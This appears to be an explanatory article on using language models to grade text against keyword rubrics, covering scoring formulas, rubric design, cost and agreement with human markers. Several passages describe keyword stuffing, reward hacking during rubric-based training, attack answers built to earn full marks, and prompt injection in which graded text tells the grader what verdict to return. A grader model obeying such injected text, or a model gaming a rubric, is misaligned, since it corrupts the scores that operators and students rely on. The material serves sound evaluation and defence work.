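# Grading text with language models against keyword rubrics: reliability, gaming and prompt injection

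## What a keyword rubric is and how a language model grades against it

In automated grading, a computer program scores written work. Earlier programs compared the words of an answer with a stored key, or learned from many answers that people had already marked. Today the program is often a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which replies to text with text. The operator gives the model a question, an answer and a list of things the answer should mention, and asks which of them the answer covers.

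A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight, a number that sets how much it counts towards the score. The language model that applies the rubric is the grader, which papers also call an LLM judge, an autograder or a verifier. If another language model wrote the text being graded, that text is a completion, meaning a model's output in reply to a prompt.

Rubrics come from school and university marking. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Han, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply them to language models and require a rubric to have criteria in plain language, an explicit structure, a division of quality into independent units, and checks that a second person could repeat. Their survey also sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric reduces every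 criterion to a yes-or-no question. A keyword rubric is an atomic rubric whose criteria mainly check whether given terms, facts or topics appear in the text.

An example is the question "What causes the seasons on Earth?", which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use as an illustration in the instructions to their graders. A keyword rubric for it might look like this:

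| No. | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons | +5 |
| 2 | Explains that the tilt changes the angle at which sunlight strikes a place during the year | +3 |
| 3 | States that the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons | +2 |
| 4 | Attributes the seasons to the Earth's changing distance from the sun | −4 |

Criteria 1 to 3 are presence criteria, which reward a text for containing something. Criterion 4 is an absence criterion, which penalises a fault, here a common mistake about the subject. Suppose a pupil writes, "The Earth leans to one side as it goes round the sun, and this lean gives us the seasons. When the northern half of the world has summer, the southern half has winter." The pupil has met criteria 1 and 3, left out the angle of the sunlight (criterion 2), and avoided the mistake about distance (criterion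 4).

### String matching and its limits

A program that searches for the exact strings "tilt", "angle" and "hemisphere" would fail this pupil, who used none of them and wrote "leans" and "half of the world" instead. It would give full marks to a line containing only those three words.

The second problem has already come up in schools. In 2020 a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles got 50% on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, a remote-learning platform, less than a second after submitting it, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*. His mother concluded that software was scanning for keywords, so he began answering with two long sentences and a list of disconnected words from the lesson. For a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, the list included "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India". He started getting perfect scores,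 according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020). According to Edgenuity's help pages, some questions were scored 0% for an answer with no keywords and 100% for an answer with at least one, while on others the percentage rose with the number of keywords.

The first problem, missed paraphrase, arises even when no one is trying to game the grader. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three automatic grading methods with human marks on 1,288 short answers that eight language models gave to reading-comprehension questions. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference, so it could reject a correct "93.5%" because the reference was "93.5". Its correlation with the human marks was 0.22. F1, which measures word overlap, reached 0.40, and the three language-model graders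 ranged from 0.65 to 0.85.

Exact matching misses more correct answers when the writer phrases them more freely, and language models phrase answers freely. In the dataset of *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, 669 answers matched the reference exactly, while a language-model grader accepted another 2,887 that did not. People checked 135 of these and found 129 correct. At that rate, exact matching would have missed about four in five of the correct answers.

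These experiments used answers of a few words, each paired with a reference answer. They are good evidence that a language model can recognise paraphrases that string comparison misses, but weaker evidence that it can grade a paragraph against a criterion that requires an explanation. The choice of model also matters a great deal. *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, found a correlation of 0.86 between Google's Gemini as grader and human raters, compared with less than 0.5 for the string measures. When a smaller Google model, Gemma-12B, graded the same 2,001 answers, 46% received a worse score than Gemini had given and 21% a better one.

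*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends exact string matching for questions with one correct figure as the answer. It describes graders written as ordinary code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but liable to reject valid variations. Model-based graders tolerate variation, but they cost more, can return different verdicts on the same text, and need calibration against human graders.

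### One grading call

A single request to the model can be enough to grade the pupil's answer. It contains fixed instructions followed by the question, the numbered rubric and the answer. Under the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues published, the model must explain for each criterion why the answer does or does not meet it, then give a verdict of true or false. The model replies in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read.

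The instructions also settle some cases that the model would otherwise grade inconsistently. A criterion with several parts is met only if the text satisfies every part. If a criterion lists items after "such as", "for example" or "including", those items are illustrations, and the text needs only one of them. For an undesirable criterion, the grader must answer whether the fault is present, so a text without the fault gets "false".

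A correct reply for the pupil's answer has four entries. Criterion 1 is true, with an explanation that the text attributes the seasons to the Earth's lean. Criterion 2 is false because the text never mentions the angle of sunlight. Criterion 3 is true, and criterion 4 is false because the text does not give distance as a cause.

Ordinary code then turns the model's judgements into a score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025) describes a school-grading system whose prompt gives the model a number, a short name and an explanation for each rubric item, but no weights. The model returns feedback and a true or false for every item, and the system computes the score from weights that the instructor has set. The system also enforces the format of the reply, so that the model cannot invent or drop an item. Because the arithmetic happens outside the model, an instructor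 who changes an item's weight can recompute every mark without grading anything again.

Other systems make one request per criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric grading, does this by default and allows a third verdict for texts that do not contain enough information to decide. It requires a written reason with every verdict so that people can audit the grades, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these reasons are rationalisations after the fact and no substitute for human review. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) includes another one-criterion prompt, with an instruction to judge meaning rather than match keywords. Judging meaning is the advantage a language model has over a string search, but the instruction does not ensure that the model does it.

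The same prompt treats prohibitions differently from Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions. For a criterion of the form "must not do X", the grader answers 1 when X is absent. Criterion 4 would then read "Does not attribute the seasons to distance" and carry a weight of +4. Either form works, but a rubric that combines this negative wording with a negative weight takes points from every pupil who avoids the mistake.

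### The score

Let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader marks criterion $k$ as met and 0 if it does not, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the score as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria that the text meets and the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the sum of all absolute weights. It lies between 0 and 1. For the rubric on the seasons, the divisor is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. The pupil earns 5 and 2 for meeting criteria 1 and 3, and 4 for avoiding the fault, so the score is 11/14, or about 0.79.

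A blank page also avoids the fault, so it scores 4/14, or 0.29. A bare list of keywords ("axial tilt, sunlight angle, opposite hemispheres") scores 1 if the grader gives it full credit, well above the score of the pupil who wrote two true sentences.

Rao and Callison-Burch use a different formula. They subtract the weight of each fault the text commits, divide by the positive weights alone (here 10), and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The two methods compare as follows:

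| Text | Criteria marked met | Credit for faults avoided | Penalties subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare keyword list, credited in full | 1, 2, 3 | 14/14 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Pupil's answer | 1, 3 | 11/14 = 0.79 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Pupil's answer with the distance mistake added | 1, 3, 4 | 7/14 = 0.50 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Blank page | none | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0/10 = 0.00 |
| Distance mistake alone | 4 | 0/14 = 0.00 | −4/10, cut off to 0.00 |

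Both formulas rank answers to the same question in the same order, except that the cut-off in the second gives a wrong answer the same score as an empty one. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) avoids that tie by keeping negative totals. The choice of formula matters more when scores are averaged over many questions or compared with a pass mark. Under the first formula, a model that returned nothing would still earn points on every question with an absence criterion, and more points where penalties make up more of the rubric, so anyone reading such an average needs to know what an empty answer scores.

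If every weight is positive, both formulas reduce to the share of the total weight that the text has earned. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) defines its score this way. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their models on rubrics with only positive weights, so the blank-page bonus does not affect their results.

### Four uses, four kinds of author

In school grading, the student who writes the text also wants the mark. RiceChem, a dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch use to test their framework, holds 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, which have 27 yes-or-no criteria in total. The answers average about 120 words, roughly the length of text that a rubric like the one on the seasons is used to grade.

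Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, apply the same method to completions. The system under test writes the text, and its developer has an interest in the result even if nobody tunes the system to the rubric. ResearcherBench has 65 questions about AI research for systems that search the literature and write reports, and it grades the reports against 931 criteria weighted from 1 to 3. *LifeSearch* (2026) tests similar systems on everyday and work tasks. It computes a weighted score for each task, then averages the scores equally so that tasks with long rubrics don't dominate.

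In search, the graded text is usually a document whose publisher has never seen the grader. To evaluate and tune their systems, search companies need relevance labels, which are judgments of whether a document is useful for a given query. They normally pay third-party labellers for these, according to *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2023). In that paper's experiments, a language model was as accurate as human labellers, although simple rewordings of the prompt changed its performance unpredictably. Pinterest now uses labels from language models to measure changes in relevance during live experiments, according to *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025). Graders in search often give one label per document instead of working through a rubric, but some methods first write a description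 of what counts as relevant to a topic and then apply it to each document, which is close to using a keyword rubric. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reviews these methods and includes an objection from the researcher Ian Soboroff, who argues that search evaluations should keep relying on independent human assessment. Publishers compete for rank, so some have a reason to write for whatever measures relevance.

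The remaining use is as a training reward. A model in training writes many completions, the grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of completion more likely. The procedure therefore searches for whatever raises the score, over far more attempts than any pupil could make.

### Misreading, empty keywords and obeyed instructions

A grader can misread a text written in good faith. Suppose the pupil had added, "so the sun feels stronger in summer". The grader might infer that the pupil had the angle of sunlight in mind and mark criterion 2 as met, which would raise the score from 0.79 to 1. This is a false positive, a criterion that the grader marks as met although the text does not meet it. Mahmoud and colleagues found inferences of this kind among their graders' recurring errors. A grader could also fail to recognise "leans" as a statement about the tilt and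 withhold five points, which would lower the pupil's original score from 0.79 to 6/14, or 0.43.

Keyword stuffing means adding the terms a grader looks for without the content they should stand for. The grader finds "axial tilt" and "hemispheres" in the text and counts the criteria as met, although the writer has stated nothing about them. This is again a false positive, but this one depends on what the writer does and can occur on every criterion at once. On the seasons question, it can raise the score from 0.29 to 1.

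Prompt injection is possible because the language model receives the graded text in the same request as the operator's instructions. The text can include an instruction to return a particular verdict, and if the grader follows that instruction, the rubric no longer determines the score. Even criterion 4 doesn't prevent this, because the grader can report that the fault is absent when it is present. Ho and colleagues listed this kind of score manipulation among the known weaknesses of language-model judges.

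All three failures can appear in the stored results as a "true" for a criterion that should have been marked "false", so an operator has to go back to the text to tell them apart. They need different remedies. A more exact criterion or a more capable model may fix a misreading, and a criterion that requires a complete statement makes a bare list harder to credit. Rewording the criteria does little against an injected instruction, because a grader that follows the instruction is no longer applying them.

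## Writing the rubric and setting up the grader

Misreadings are easiest to prevent while the operator is still writing the rubric, before anyone submits a text. The operator then decides how many criteria to give the grader at once, what it should return, which examples to include and how many times to grade each text.

### From keywords to claims

A criterion can name a topic or state a claim that the text has to make. Topics are quicker to write, and they suit questions that only ask for names. For an explanation they give too much away, because a word can appear in a list or in a false sentence. The first three criteria on the seasons look like this in both forms:

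| Keyword form | Examples it credits | Claim form | Example it credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions axial tilt | "axial tilt"; "axial tilt has no effect on the seasons" | States that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons | "this lean gives us the seasons" |
| Mentions the angle of sunlight | "sunlight angle" | States that, because of the tilt, sunlight strikes a place more steeply at some times of year than at others | "the sun climbs higher in June because our half leans towards it" |
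| Mentions the hemispheres | "opposite hemispheres"; "both hemispheres have summer in July" | States that one hemisphere has summer while the other has winter | "when the northern half has summer, the southern half has winter" |

A grader that applies the keyword form faithfully must give the bare list of terms 14/14 and the pupil's answer 11/14. Under the claim form, the list scores 4/14, the same as a blank page, and the pupil's answer still scores 11/14. A careless grader can still read a claim into the list, but the claim form lets a reviewer identify that verdict as an error.

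*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires criteria to be atomic, self-contained and non-overlapping. An atomic criterion covers one requirement that the grader can judge on its own. If a single line asked for both the tilt and the angle of sunlight, the pupil would get nothing for the half he knew; with two lines he earns five of the eight points. But splitting can go too far. If "states that the tilt causes the seasons" is split into "mentions tilt" and "mentions seasons", neither criterion covers the causal link.

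A self-contained criterion includes the facts that the grader needs. "Gives the correct cause of the seasons" requires the grader to recall the cause, while "States that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons" supplies it. Overlapping criteria give credit twice for the same content. If another criterion gave credit for naming the Earth's axis, one sentence about the tilt would earn both credits.

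### Faults, weights and caps

A rubric that checks only whether required content is present cannot penalise an error that appears alongside it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but then places it in Asia. The reply gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital.

An absence criterion closes such a gap if its author foresaw the mistake. Criterion 4 on the seasons penalises an answer that attributes them to the Earth's changing distance from the sun. Another pupil might write, "The tilt brings one half of the world nearer the sun, so that half has summer while the other has winter." This is a different mistake, because it concerns the distance of one hemisphere rather than the whole Earth. A literal grader would leave criterion 4 unmarked and award 11/14, the same score the first pupil earned with two true sentences.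 Criterion 4 should therefore read "Attributes the seasons to a difference in distance from the sun, whether of the whole Earth or of one hemisphere", which lowers the wrong answer's score to 7/14. A catch-all such as "contains a false statement about the seasons" would cover more mistakes, but it relies on the grader's knowledge of the subject.

The weights determine whether correct material can outweigh a serious error. An answer that meets criteria 1 to 3 but also makes the distance mistake scores 10/14, or 0.71, which passes if the pass mark is 0.6. The operator can raise the penalty or add a cap, a rule in the scoring code that, for example, holds the total at 0.3 whenever the grader finds the distance mistake. One wrong verdict can then decide the whole grade, so a cap is best suited to faults that the grader recognises reliably. When presence criteria hold most of the weight, a writer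 gains more by adding material than by removing errors.

### Rubrics written by a model

An expert knows which mistakes people make but can't write a separate rubric for each of several thousand questions, whereas a language model can write one from the question alone. According to Yang and colleagues, these generated rubrics can fail by omitting a criterion or by leaving one underspecified, for instance by asking for a definition without saying what the right definition is.

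The RubricArmor method looks for these gaps before anyone uses the rubric. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion and still fail the task. A grader confirms that the answer earns full marks, and a quality judge, which is not given the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair step then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. It runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change. On the seasons rubric, a successful attack would be the "nearer the sun" answer with a correct remark about the angle of sunlight added, and the repair would be the new wording of criterion 4.

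Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of replies in which one was known to be better, using nine sets from three benchmarks. A rubric got a pair right if it scored the better reply higher, and a tie counted as half. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote in one attempt got 70.1% of pairs right, averaged over the nine sets. Attack and repair raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. On JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. When the attacker described possible defects without writing out a bad answer, accuracy reached only 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets it fell below that of the unrevised rubrics.

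The gain depended heavily on the model that wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench it was 11.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.9 for GLM-5.1, which started much higher. Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models using the rubrics as rewards, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. GPT-4.1-mini did the grading during training and GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family, judged the outcome, so both may miss the same flaws.

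Accuracy on ready-made pairs doesn't measure how often a new attacker could still fool the finished rubric. The same language model also serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer in these experiments, so its mistakes about the subject can end up in the rubric.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured successful attacks directly, on questions for which a good rubric is unusually hard to write. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a few documents and a question that pushes for a conclusion they can't support. An honest answer says that the documents don't support the conclusion. A certificate, which the rubric writer never sees, sets out what an answer may and may not claim. Another 48 tasks look similar but do have a supported answer, to catch rubrics that simply reward refusal.

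Eleven language models wrote rubrics from the questions and documents. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an attack, an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the attack and an honest reference answer against the rubric, and Claude Opus 5 checked whether the attack violated the certificate. A rubric counted as exploited if the attack violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest answer.

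One task requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of Covid-19. The documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet misunderstood the question and wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as though the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. The rubric's notes also capped the score for a refusal, which could earn nothing on 30 of the 100 points and at most partial credit on another 55. The attack scored 100 and the honest answer 36.

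On the 150 tasks all eleven models worked on, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks it ranged from 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues had picked those tasks because at least two of three reference models failed on them. No attack succeeded against 45 rubrics that followed the certificates. This suggests that a robust rubric is possible even for these tasks, but the comparison favours those rubrics because the certificates also decided what counted as a violation.

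Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful handling of the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant at the usual threshold, without correcting for the three comparisons.

The absolute rates are much less certain than they look. Qin and colleagues used one set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only the model that checked for violations. The exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates also depend partly on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some drafts that held up and others that failed. The range of 8% to 26% is also not an estimate for an ordinary keyword rubric, because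 a question about the seasons has an answer.

Neither study compares generated rubrics with expert ones for the same questions, but their results support treating a generated rubric as a draft. Before using it, the operator can try to write a bad answer that earns full marks and ask someone who knows the subject whether a good answer gets the score it deserves.

### All criteria in one call, or one call each

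Sending the whole rubric in one request is cheaper than sending each criterion separately, because the model processes the question and the answer only once. Separate requests keep the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to build a pointwise grader, which scores one text at a time instead of choosing between two:

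- Single rubric: one request contains the instructions, the whole rubric and the text, and the model returns a score.
- Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with a role for the grader to play, decision rules and examples.
- List of items: the grader judges one element per request and answers 0 or 1, and code adds up the answers.
- Criteria decomposition: a language model breaks a descriptive scale into criteria and sub-criteria, and an optimiser sets their weights to reduce the error on 85 synthetic answers.
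- Automatic prompt optimisation: the software framework DSPy searches for instructions and example answers that reduce the error on synthetic answers.

The test material was 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques, and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. Human graders had scored all of it, with doctoral-level biologists marking the two biology sets. Dev and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, and normalised it so that different scales could be compared. They used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Averaging their published figures over the five models gives these errors, in per cent:

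| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The study's headline figure, a cut in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, shows the value of a better model, although the study credits the single rubric. The figure compares the five models with two weaker ones, GPT-4.1 nano and the older open model Prometheus, which received the same single-rubric prompt. The table compares the methods, and the single rubric has the lowest average error on three of the four sets.

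The exception is the biology set, which most resembles a keyword rubric because each question has its own list of 1 to 22 items. Judging one item at a time did best on average there, because it helped the smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest trying item-by-item grading with small models or long lists.

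Dev and colleagues offer several reasons for the weak results of the elaborate methods. A longer, more detailed rubric can add noise, and an optimiser can fit itself to synthetic answers that don't resemble the real ones. Larger models can handle many criteria at once, so they gain little from having them separated. The study's design may also have helped the single-rubric method, which used the original human rubrics unchanged, while metaprompting and decomposition replaced them with a model's version. Decomposition's poor results are therefore evidence against having a model rewrite a good rubric at least as much as against splitting one up. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, and all five models it tested date from 2024 or 2025.

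There is better evidence for separate calls where the operator wants independent sub-scores. A marker's overall impression of a text can pull all its sub-scores in the same direction, which examiners call a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had six inexpensive models mark Brazilian exam essays on five competencies, in one call and then in five. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained among the sub-scores after a statistical model had allowed for essay quality and marker severity. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16 with separate calls, and five of the six models showed a reduction. Sunkavalli added this test after the main study, and it doesn't show that the separate marks were more accurate.

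Separate calls cost less than the number of requests suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three low-priced models both ways on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion. Their figures imply these bills for the whole set:

| Grader | One call per criterion | Whole rubric in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about $1.80 | about $1.00 |
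| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about $4.20 | about $3.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about $20.50 | about $11.50 |

Accuracy gave little reason to choose between separate calls and a single call. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three graders with a classifier whose verdicts stayed fixed. The graders were significantly more accurate than the classifier in four of 27 comparisons with separate calls and in three with a single call.

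### Explanations, output format and examples

The usual argument for asking for the explanation before the verdict is that a language model writes its reply from left to right, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. This argument is weaker for reasoning models, and neither the RAND study nor Rao and Callison-Burch's tested the order. Reviewers can check an explanation more easily if the grader has to quote the words that meet the criterion. Longer reasoning costs more money. At a high reasoning setting in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, Gemini's bill roughly doubled, and the three graders beat the classifier in two comparisons instead of four.

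Getting graders to return structured output is now only a minor problem. Zhao and colleagues at first asked for JSON in the prompt without enforcing it, and had to regrade fewer than 1% of answers because of invalid replies. A well-formed reply can still contain an impossible value. Some of Sunkavalli's graders returned marks such as 100 on a scale that rises in steps of 40, and a rule set in advance moved them to the nearest permitted mark. A format that accepts only "true", "false" and perhaps "cannot assess" prevents impossible values.

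The operator also has to decide how to score a criterion when the grader returns no verdict on it. Suppose the grader returns nothing for criterion 2 on the pupil's answer, which never mentions the angle of sunlight. If the code counts the criterion as unmet, the pupil scores 11/14. If the code drops it from the calculation, he scores 11/11.

Worked examples are answers that a person has already graded, which the prompt shows to the model before the new answer. Zhao and colleagues tested them on three collections of short student answers, in computer science, communication networks and school science. The grader saw no examples, five random ones, or the five that most resembled the new answer. The table gives GPT-4o's typical error (root mean square error) on a scale of 0 to 100:

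| Collection | No examples | Five random | Five most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Communication networks | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| School science | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |

These graders gave one overall mark without a rubric, so the examples had to convey the whole standard. Examples may add less when the prompt also has a detailed rubric. In a separate test on more than 3,000 mathematical proofs, Zhao and colleagues added a seven-item rubric to a prompt that already had similar examples, and the marks improved significantly on two of four questions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. Automatic optimisation failed in the RAND study, where DSPy drew its examples from synthetic answers, which suggests that the source of examples matters. The most useful examples are probably real answers that only just meet or miss a criterion.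 For criterion 2, one example could show that "the sun feels stronger in summer" earns nothing. The new answer goes last, after a boundary that marks it as material to grade.

### Temperature, repeated grading and cost

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, though identical requests can still produce different replies. Some vendors fix the setting. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, runs only at 1.0. In a small check by Rao and Callison-Burch, it gave the same verdict again on 71 of 82 criteria.

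Sunkavalli measured how much repeated marking improves reliability by having twelve models mark 977 Brazilian essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Nine models met the study's reliability threshold with a single marking, and the other three needed two. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, and one model became fully deterministic at a temperature of zero. Temperature had little effect on how harshly the models marked, with average shifts of at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

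Averaging more markings made the scores steadier without making them accurate. The best model came closer to the human marks than the second person did on only one of four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained people. The same applies to single criteria. If a grader gives varying verdicts on whether "leans" means tilt, a majority of three will settle it. But if it reads "the sun feels stronger" as a reference to the angle of sunlight every time, ten repeats will return ten false positives. Money for repeats is often better spent on rewording the criterion.

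Changing the model can shift scores far more than changing the temperature. The average mark on the Brazilian essays was 133 points lower, out of 1,000, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The operator should request a fixed version of the model where the vendor offers one, and record that version's name with every grade.

All of these set-ups are cheap compared with human graders. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 with a single rubric cost less than a thousandth as much as their non-expert graders. The model's error was 3 percentage points lower than the graders' on essays and not significantly different on the biology answers, but only three people marked each set.

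The cheapest graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment were two classifiers, Jev (used in the comparisons above) and Perplexity's Decider. They return a probability for each permitted verdict, without a written explanation. Jev judged all 5,003 combinations for about six cents, and the Decider cost slightly less. On RiceChem's student chemistry answers, Jev matched the human verdict 81.0% of the time and the Decider 80.3%, against 76.1% to 79.2% for the three language models. Jev's maker warns that it may read negation too literally, so it is safer to rewrite a criterion such as "does not attribute the seasons to distance" as "attributes the seasons to distance" and give it a negative weight.

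## Measuring whether the grader agrees with people

To measure a grader's accuracy, the operator needs texts that people have marked against the same rubric. The operator then compares the human and grader verdicts on each criterion for each text, counting how often they match and in which direction they differ.

A single human marker is a weak reference, because when the grader and the marker disagree, either could be wrong. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used the majority verdict of three senior physicians, who had not written the rubrics and who judged each criterion without seeing one another's verdicts.

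### Agreement, kappa and macro-F1

Take 1,000 verdicts on yes-no criteria. People marked 100 of the criteria as met and 900 as not met, and the grader's verdicts compare with theirs as follows:

| | People: met | People: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 60 true positives | 40 false positives |
| Grader: not met | 40 false negatives | 860 true negatives |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match, here (60 + 860)/1,000, or 92%. That is only slightly better than the 90% a program would reach by answering "not met" every time.

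Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, if both sides kept their own proportions of "met" and "not met" but handed out the verdicts at random. Both sides say "met" 10% of the time here, so $p_e$ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The program that always answers "not met" gets 0.

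Macro-F1 deals with the same problem by giving the rare verdict as much influence as the common one. It uses the same kind of formula as the F1 for word overlap, applied to verdicts instead of words. For each verdict $c$ ("met" or "not met"),

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

where the three counts treat $c$ as the positive verdict. For "met" this gives 120/200 = 0.60, and for "not met" it gives 1,720/1,800 = 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.78. The program that always answers "not met" scores 0.47.

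Raw agreement also depends on the share of criteria that people marked as met. If that share were half and the grader's error rates on met and unmet criteria stayed the same, agreement would drop to 78%, while kappa would still be 0.56. Kappa can change with the share too, and would be 0.61 if people had marked 30% of the criteria as met. Readers therefore need to know the share to interpret either figure.

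The false-positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the grader credits, 40/900 or 4.4%. The false-negative rate is the share of met criteria that it misses, 40/100 or 40%. The same 40 false positives are 4% of all 1,000 verdicts and 40% of the 100 credits the grader gave. Papers use "false positives" for more than one of these percentages, so readers have to check the denominator.

### Marks on a scale

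Some rubrics ask for a mark from, say, 0 to 3. Plain kappa treats a 2 in place of a 3 as no better than a 0 in place of a 3. Weighted kappa takes the size of the error into account, and its most common form, quadratically weighted kappa, squares the distance between the two marks:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of texts that the person marked $i$ and the grader marked $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose people gave each of the marks 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 25 answers, and two graders each matched 60 of the 100 marks. The first grader's errors swap 0s with 1s and 2s with 3s in equal numbers, so every error is off by one. The second grader's errors swap 0s with 2s and 1s with 3s in equal numbers, so every error is off by two. Plain kappa is 0.47 for both graders, but weighted kappa is 0.84 for the first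 and 0.36 for the second.

Agreement falls when the scale has more grades. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a lower kappa with three or five grades than with two. On the five-grade set, the model marked many "Irrelevant" answers as "Partially Correct".

Correlation, another common measure for graded scales, isn't affected by constant differences. A grader that gives every essay 200 points less than a human does still correlates perfectly with the human. The twelve models that Sunkavalli tested on Brazilian essays all had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Weighted kappa reflects such an offset but combines it with every other error, so the operator should report the average difference separately. This difference matters most at a pass mark. In Sunkavalli's worst case, calibrating a model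 against essays with human marks cut the share of wrongful fails from 56% to 10%. Using between 30 and 100 such essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Consistency is easier to measure than agreement with people because it needs no human marks. The operator runs the grader on the same texts several times and counts how often the verdict changes.

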